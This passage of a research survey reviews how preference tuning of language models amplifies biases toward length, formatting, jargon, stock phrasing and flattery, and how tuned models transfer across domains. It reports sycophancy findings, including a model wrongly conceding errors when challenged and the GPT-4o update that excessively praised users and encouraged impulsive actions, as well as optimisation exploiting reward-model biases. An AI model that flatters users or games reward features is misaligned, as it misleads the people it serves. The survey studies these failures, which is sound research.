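Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. The tanh function levels off, so extra length adds little once an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. For example, a model with no real advantage, φ = 1, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a raw win rate of 68%. Setting φ to zero gives a controlled rate of 50%. But φ also includes the effect of anything that accompanies length, so the correction can also remove credit for useful detail that needed the extra words.

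### Suppressing length can raise another bias

A length penalty discourages long answers but does not determine what replaces them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested whether optimisation then exploits another feature that the reward model favours. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a recent open reward model and subtracting λ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They trained four runs at each of three penalties. To measure confidence, they asked the tuned models trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right.

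| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

At the strongest penalty, the models were more confident and more often wrong. Their confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. GRPO training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not GRPO itself.

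Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and hedges add tokens, so a length penalty further favors dropping them. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not measure whether confidence was increasing the tuned models' reward. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The results come from one small model and one reward model.

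Length is also correlated with flattery. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length might therefore favour flattery, although in the GRPO runs the models did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

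They also retested two published methods for removing length bias from a reward model's scores, using five reward models to pick the best of several answers. One method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. This cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind length-controlled win rates. But a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with one reward model.

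The other method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It brought the same-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of them, so correcting for length does not always make results worse.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked, shifted the bias or went too far. In their proof, the same corrected reward model gets identical test results in four cases but leads to different outcomes because the starting models differ. Developers therefore need to measure the tuned model's own answers, and to check features that the correction didn't target. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to confirm that a correction had worked without shifting the bias or going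 too far.

### When the pairs favour short answers

DPO itself does not favour length, and preference pairs with shorter chosen answers can push a model towards shorter answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara wanted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about 265 articles from memory. They first trained it on synthetic text about the articles, then built preference pairs in which the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. In the multiple-choice half of the data, chosen answers averaged 61 words and rejected ones 135, and the rejected answer was longer in 98% of pairs.

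About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so the model learned about style rather than facts from most pairs. Ordinary DPO cut the average output from 28 words to 15, and accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6%.

Their alternative, style-debiased DPO, uses GPT-5-mini to find the pairs whose rejected answer is correct, and reverses those preferences. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. With $p$ at about one-third, the weight is about one-half. The unchanged third of the pairs then pushes the model towards the reference style at full weight, while the reversed two-thirds push it away at half weight, so the two effects cancel.

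The cancellation holds only at the very start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. But the rejected answers varied widely in length, and their log-probability sums varied with it. Two-thirds of the pairs now favoured the longer answer. The outputs also grew longer, averaging 200 words at the best checkpoint, where accuracy rose to 59.2%, and 382 words at the end of training.

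Some of the extra text was useful. At the best checkpoint, the model usually recalled the relevant part of the article before answering. It reliably answered 443 questions that both the ordinary DPO model and the model before preference tuning got wrong, and the recalled text typically contained the answer. On 303 other questions the reverse happened, often because the model gave a coherent but false version of the story.

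The later growth was mostly padding. The median output length rose only from 140 to 150 words between the best checkpoint and the last, while the share of outputs over 1,000 words rose from 2.8% to 14%. In these long outputs, the model typically answered near the beginning and then repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit. When they contained a valid answer, it was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 60% for normal outputs.

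By contrast, training with SamPO on the same pairs shrank outputs to two words, "Answer:" and a letter, with an accuracy of 57.3%. Output length also depended on the learning rate. Doubling it raised the average output of ordinary DPO from 15 words to 223, although the median was only 35, and more than a third of the outputs contained no valid answer.

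## Formatting, flattery and stock phrasing

Flattery, jargon and a chatty tone are harder to measure than length, because researchers have to decide what to look for and how to recognise it before they can estimate how much annotators reward it.

### Finding the features that win

One approach starts from a list of features. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the annotator's choice:

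$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and $w_i$ is the weight the regression gives that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score written as a sum of named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

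Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest. Tuning can amplify an effect of this size. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 92%. But annotators also rewarded truthfulness, which discourages agreement when the user is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

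A list can contain only what its makers thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead discovered features automatically in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few recurring patterns, learns 32 patterns in these differences. About four are active in a typical pair.
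2. A language model reads pairs in which a pattern is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model tests the description on new pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning when both answers are equally long.

Predictions from these features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a reward model's did. The features also matched 60% of the reasons that annotators in Community Alignment wrote for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The table gives examples from five datasets and shows the change in predicted win rate in percentage points. LMArena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and the Reddit data compares users' replies to posts.

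| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); asserting definite opinions (−8) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
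| Community Alignment | Concrete steps instead of advice on mindset (+17); optimism (+12) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10); informal language (+7) | – |

Across the datasets, annotators liked direct, relevant answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any compared feature. Developers often pool such datasets, so a single reward model ends up averaging preferences from different settings.

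The regression shows which features accompany winning answers, but these may not be what annotators cared about. For example, hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the sustainability result, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

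Finding such a feature also lets developers repair the data. On LMArena, many votes against refusals went to unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which this feature was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where random guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

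### Changing one feature at a time

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of formatting by comparing answers with copies that had one kind of formatting removed and were otherwise unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, preferred the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%, counting ties as half a win. In existing preference data, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. It also favoured answers with emojis and links, while people did not.

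Jargon and vagueness can't just be deleted from an answer, so in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature. They then had it rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that the versions with and without it both carried traces of rewriting. They tested five features on 100 questions each. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four open reward models and three commercial models.

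Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time. Formatting was the exception for reward models, which disagreed with people on only about 13% of pairs, as both strongly preferred structured answers. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs because they chose the worse-written version far more often. The preference for structured answers therefore comes largely from people, while the preference for jargon is mostly exaggerated by the models. In a sample of the reward models' training data, answers with jargon won only 54% of comparisons against answers without it.

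The reward models disagreed with people on 41% of the flattery pairs, which is not far from chance. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the models did so at roughly the same rate, but two unrelated judges with those rates would disagree on about half the pairs. Some of the disagreement in these comparisons is also noise in the human verdicts, since each pair had only three judges.

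A reward model can acquire a formatting bias from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without formatting. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and in a separate run its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The bias is unusually easy to learn from these pairs because the answers differ only in formatting. In ordinary data, formatted answers usually differ in content too, so the same number of formatted winners would probably have less effect.

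Online training then increased the bias. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bold text and as many lists as offline DPO on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift in a wider set of features, including tone and conciseness. In each round the model wrote new answers in its current style, and the judge rewarded the favoured features again. The paper's remedy is to give each prompt a target style, chosen so that the overall mix of styles matches the original data, and to state that style in the model's instructions. This raised the length-controlled win rate 2.1 points more than ordinary online DPO did. GPT-4o identified the features, so its judgement affects the measured drift.

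Removing formatted pairs can prevent the bias, but in experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They had more success with a model that gives each answer separate scores for quality and formatting, with the quality score trained to be uncorrelated with bold text and lists. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

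Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had deliberately been made worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by 4 to 5 points for formatting and flattery. They had not preferred formatting or flattery more than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected, as some corrections for length do.

### Style control on LMArena

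Voters' taste for formatting also affects how developers rank finished models. LMArena fits a Bradley-Terry model to its votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \phi_k z_k\Big)$$

θ is a model's strength and each $z_k$ measures how far the two answers differ in length, headings, lists or bold text. The measure is the difference divided by the total, put on a common scale. For example, 12 bold phrases against 4 give (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5 before scaling. The regression estimates the effects $\phi_k$ together with the strengths, and the leaderboard then ranks models by θ alone, as if their answers all had the same style. When the site introduced the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude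 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Like the length-controlled win rate, style control can remove credit for a real improvement, such as a list that makes instructions easier to follow. It also doesn't adjust for features it doesn't list, including flattery and willingness to answer harmful requests. Movva and colleagues recomputed LMArena ratings after reversing the votes against refusals of toxic requests. The ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

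### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

Flattery is harder to correct than formatting because users often like it and agreement is sometimes right. But in tests by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, the largest drop among the models tested.

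On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

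In a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

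OpenAI released the update after it did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to miss sycophancy, because users may like it.

### How a taste for familiar text reduces variety

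Some preferences make a model's answers more alike even if annotators never compare those answers with one another. *Verbalized Sampling* derives such an effect from the preference for familiar text. It assumes that an answer's reward has two parts, its true usefulness and a bonus for familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In this formula, α is the weight that annotators give to familiarity, and familiarity means the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. The optimum of preference tuning multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The familiarity part of that factor is $\exp(\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining the powers gives

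$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a model can tell three equally good jokes, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common joke has become more likely and the other two less likely. With a larger α or a smaller β, nearly all the probability goes to the first joke. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse".

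*Verbalized Sampling* measures α on 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating, taken from HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset. Annotators tended to rate the more familiar answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when familiarity was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These values have to be divided by the answer's length before they go into the formula, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 becomes an α of 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, that gives an exponent of 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

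The effect can still be large, because the total log-probabilities of long answers differ greatly. A gap of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the familiar answer's odds relative to the other by 1.42 to the power of 10, or about 33.

It is less certain that this reflects a taste for the familiar, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable. The paper also reports that across four other datasets, base models gave the chosen answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of comparisons. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4, so the pattern isn't confined to human annotators.

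The narrowing is also partly reversible without retraining. When the researchers asked the models for several answers, each with its probability, instead of just one, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The tuned models could still produce the less common answers but seldom did when asked for only one.

### Overused words and stock stories

Readers notice the narrowing most easily in particular words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", whose increased use in scientific abstracts suggested the influence of language models. They found no evidence that model architecture, algorithm choice or training data explained the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with preference tuning contributing to it, but an exploratory study of readers was inconclusive because participants seemed to react differently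 to "delve" than to the other words.

Juzek and Ward found stronger evidence in their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They identified words that a tuned Llama model used more than its untuned counterpart, then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them. The experiment shows that human choices can reward these words, but it can't show that annotators caused the overuse in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's comparisons are private and other stages of training could have contributed.

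The cause may be easier to trace in stories, because one recent model has public training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Eleven words accounted for much of the sameness, and 88% of the stories contained at least one of them. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character named Elias. The name appeared about 900 times as often as it does in contemporary novels.

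They then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. The words were rare in the pretraining text and appeared in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining. The share of stories containing them rose from 3% in the SFT data to 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

That trend is consistent with an influence of preference data but does not prove it. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. If the rejected stories contained as many lighthouses, the comparisons would not have trained the model to favour them. Overall frequency may also be a poor guide to what the model learned about open-ended requests. Much of the training fiction was fan fiction about existing characters, while the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic ones, which are closer to a typical response to "Write a story".

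Amplification could in principle close the gap. If a model used these words in 3% of its stories before preference tuning, a 63:37 preference for them at β = 0.1 would raise that to 88%. Nobody has shown that annotators have such a preference. Hamilton and Mimno instead suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this.

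Banning a model's favourite names doesn't restore variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. When they banned the most common names, the models settled on new ones and used more invented names. It worked much better to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names, then have a program choose a set with few names from earlier stories. This lowered the chance that two characters drawn at random shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

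### Models that vary too much

Some tuned models give varied answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how varied models' and people's answers are. They used the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by the same chance for two people's answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half the effective variety of people, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do. For computer programs, which rarely match exactly, they used average similarity instead.

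They tested four small instruction-tuned models. On opinion surveys, where the models answered as members of a given demographic group, three had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the two Gemma models varied less than human programmers, but the two Qwen models varied more, with the lowest ratio at 0.74. Some of that extra variety may be of little use, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs were included if they were valid Python, even if they didn't solve the problem.

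Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. On the surveys, all four models came within 10% of human variety after about 3,000 examples, although very small training sets had first made one model much less varied. The experiment didn't test preference tuning, which has a different target. SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of answers in its data, so more data should bring the model's variety closer to that of people. More preference data only gives a more precise measure of annotators' tastes, which a model tuned at a low β will still exaggerate.

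## Training on one domain and answering in another

Developers collect preferences on some kinds of prompt, but people then ask the tuned model about anything they like. A domain here is a kind of prompt together with the conventions for answering it, such as Reddit posts and the short summaries their authors add. When the domain changes, the reward model may misjudge unfamiliar answers, or the language model that writes the answers may be worse at the new task. A better reward model doesn't solve the second problem, because it can't select a good news summary if the language model never writes one.

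### Why scores stop working on unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and in every pair of Reddit summaries the more accurate one is also the only one that mentions the poster's question. Training can then determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on mentioning the question, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit the labels equally well.

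When a news article has an accurate summary with no question and an inaccurate summary with one, the three versions give the accurate summary an 88%, 12% and 50% chance of winning. Testing them on more Reddit pairs of the same kind would not have revealed this difference.

The same problem appears in theory. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove for linear reward models that the error from training on $n$ examples is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves the bound. But the proof requires "feature coverage", which means roughly that the data vary in every feature the reward depends on. The Reddit data in the example do not meet this requirement, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

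Real reward models perform moderately worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. They used HelpSteer3-Preference, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness, and three other datasets for harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained the same models on the original labels, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the dataset.

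Some datasets have noisier labels than others, so comparing raw accuracy between them would be misleading. In HH-RLHF, for example, crowdworkers and researchers often disagreed, so any reward model will score lower there. Le and colleagues therefore compared each model with one trained on the original labels of the dataset being tested. Models trained on weak labels scored 1.0 point lower than this baseline on their own dataset and 6.4 points lower on the others. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the other 5.2 would have remained if the models had been trained on original labels.

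Part of the loss seems to come from how much training changes the model. When Le and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the model's internal activity, the average shortfall on other datasets fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The benefit varied a lot. A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat its weak teacher by 8.2 points on HH-RLHF, up from 1.5 without the penalty, while a Qwen model trained on the same data finished 2.6 points below its teacher. Stopping the Llama run early recovered some of the gain without extra computation. The experiments can't show which difference between the datasets causes the loss, because the prompts, answer styles, annotator instructions and annotators all change at once.

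### Early tests on summaries and instructions

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed comparison of what each training stage contributes in a new domain. They tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 human summaries for SFT and 64,000 comparisons for the reward model. They then tested it on news articles, using GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones.

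The reward model did almost as well on news as on Reddit, agreeing with annotators on 71.6% of news comparisons and 75.8% of Reddit comparisons. Annotators also agreed less with one another about news, so the reward model may not have become worse. The tuned models did perform worse on news. To find out why, Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. If both models had been worse on news, best-of-16 should have shown their combined losses. Its performance fell by exactly as much as that of the SFT model alone, which indicates that the drop came from how the summaries were written rather than how they were scored.

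Models tuned with PPO beat SFT models by a similar margin on Reddit and news, so preference tuning improved performance without improving transfer between domains. In instruction following, however, PPO's advantage over SFT grew on prompts that combined several dependent steps in one request, which were very unlike anything in the training set. On prompts that differed less from the training set, win rates fell by about the same amount for both methods.

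PPO's gains came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's, in both wording and meaning. PPO's summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and lowered quality, although in theory it should have restored variety.

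### Five tuning methods, from Reddit to the news

That study covered one tuning method on models that are now old. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the transfer from Reddit to news with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared SFT with five preference-tuning methods. These were DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO, which needs only a good or bad label on each answer, and ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a preference term in one stage. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each summary against the human-written one.

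The table shows Llama's win rates when all its tuning data came from Reddit.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

Tuning on Reddit with DPO improved the model on news as well as on Reddit. It raised the pretrained model's win rate by 45 percentage points on Reddit and 42 on news. Percentage points compress differences near the ends of the scale, but the odds of winning show a similar pattern, rising about 11-fold on Reddit and 7-fold on news. Karouzos and colleagues single out DPO for the size of its gap between domains and describe such gaps as degradation, which suggests that tuning made the model worse at news. Most of DPO's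 gap existed before tuning.

A method can also have a small gap because it did poorly on the domain it was trained on. DPO, GRPO and PPO finished within two points of one another on news, so their gaps differ because of their Reddit scores. On Reddit, PPO did worse than SFT alone and even slightly worse than the pretrained model. A developer who chose the method with the smallest gap would therefore choose PPO, even though it failed to learn its training task.

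There is some doubt about which run the DPO row describes. The paper reports two Llama runs with DPO on Reddit pairs, one of which skipped SFT. Its discussion and a later table attribute the scores of 89.87% and 58.09% to the run with SFT, but the order of rows in the main table suggests that these belong to the run without it, and that SFT followed by DPO scored 85.17% and 38.29%. DPO added 22 points to SFT's win rate on news if the discussion is right, but only 2 if the row order is right, which would mean that the learning hardly transferred. The discussion is more likely to be right, but a claim about how well DPO generalises shouldn't rest on this row alone. The same doubt affects KTO and ORPO, whose runs on Reddit data scored between 35% and 51% on news.

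OLMo improved much less. Its win rate on news was 39% before tuning and between 39% and 43% after tuning on Reddit data, except for one ORPO run that reached 54%. DPO didn't even improve its Reddit summaries. But when SFT used a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, DPO on the same pairs raised OLMo's win rate to 88% on Reddit and 67% on news, even though the mixed SFT alone had changed almost nothing. Such a large jump from a small change in training suggests that the results depend heavily on training details, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

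Safety training also transferred unevenly. Karouzos and colleagues tuned models on pairs about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. An answer counted as safe if OpenAI's automated moderation service didn't flag it. Llama scored 32.9% on the violence prompts before tuning. After KTO, it scored 70.5% in one run and 35.5% in another. The two runs differed only in whether SFT came first.

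### Cooking advice in an engineer's voice

Some domain shifts barely change win rates. Karouzos and colleagues tuned the same models on questions and answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested them on AskCulinary, a cooking forum. The judge compared each model's answer with a reply that Reddit users had preferred. After SFT and DPO on engineering data, Llama won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering and 61.5% on cooking.

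The near-zero gaps hide a loss in the other model, OLMo. After SFT on engineering answers, OLMo won 61.3% on engineering and 64.4% on cooking. Runs with DPO, KTO, PPO or GRPO stayed within about 1.5 points of that on engineering, but won only 57% to 59% on cooking, close to the pretrained model's 57%. Preference tuning on engineering questions had removed most or all of SFT's gain on cooking. "Degradation" is the right word here, although a gap of 3 points does not show it. Llama showed no consistent loss.

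Tuning also changed the style of the answers, which the win rates don't measure. When asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the Llama model tuned on engineering answers wrote mostly about fat running off the pan, smoke and the risk of fire, while the pretrained model wrote about flavouring the gravy. GPT-5-nano tended to judge the tuned model's answer helpful because it was clear and gave reasons.

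To see how much this mattered, Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to favour common kitchen terms and penalise needless technical jargon. Models tuned only on engineering data then scored 3 to 4 points lower. The drop is modest, and some of it may come from explicitly instructing the judge to penalise jargon, but it shows that a judge with general instructions can miss a fault that a cook would notice.

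The judge, GPT-5-nano, is only roughly reliable. Three volunteers per forum compared 60 pairs of answers, and the judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80% of the pairs that weren't ties. The volunteers agreed with one another about as often, 69% on engineering and 77% on cooking. Neither the volunteers nor the judge needed to know anything about cooking, so the check can't show that the advice was good.

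### Adding text from the new domain

The cheapest remedy is to train the model on some answers from the new domain before preference tuning, which requires no new preferences. Karouzos and colleagues tried this with the human-written news summaries, and they also tried synthetic preference pairs, which they call pseudo-labels. To make the pairs, they had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, write up to three summaries of each article, and they labeled each one as preferred to the human-written summary without anyone comparing the two.

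The table gives Llama's results, with a measure of how much 16 summaries of the same news article differ in meaning. The measure is one minus the summaries' average similarity, so identical summaries would score zero.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit pairs | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
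| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit pairs | 87.7% | 68.5% | 0.21 |
| SFT on the larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| SFT and DPO on synthetic news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07 |
| SFT and GRPO on synthetic news pairs | 87.2% | 80.2% | 0.25 |

Mixed SFT alone brought Llama to about the same level on news as DPO on Reddit pairs, and combining the two added a further 10 points. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that the weakness was in the writing. A model trained on examples of news summaries can then use preferences that people expressed about something else.

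The order of training made a large difference. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave only 35.2%, which is odd because it ends with training on news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarising skill learned from Reddit. But SFT on news alone reached 54.9%, so that explanation holds only if the Reddit stage did harm. Adding DPO on Reddit pairs to the better order raised the win rate to 65.6%.

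Training on synthetic pairs produced by far the highest win rates, and a tenth of the pairs worked about as well as all 287,000. With that tenth, the win rate on news was 83.7% for SFT and 77.1% for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the relevance of the domain matters more than the amount of data.

In their results, models trained only on synthetic news data won about 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts, more than any model tuned on Reddit data. Relevance to news can't explain that. More probably, the smaller model learned to write like the larger one, and the judge favors that style in any domain. In a sample of 200 synthetic news pairs, the judge, GPT-5-nano, chose the larger model's summary over the human one 96.5% of the time. A model that imitates those summaries will do well with the same judge, whether or not newspaper readers would prefer them. SFT on the larger model's text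 also did better than any method that used the pairs as preferences, which fits this explanation.

The loss of variety has the same origin. It was as severe after SFT on the synthetic summaries as after DPO, so amplifying annotators' tastes can't be the main cause. The model had copied the repetitive style of the synthetic summaries. Its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends. A model tuned on Reddit pairs began its summary of the travel article with the island itself.

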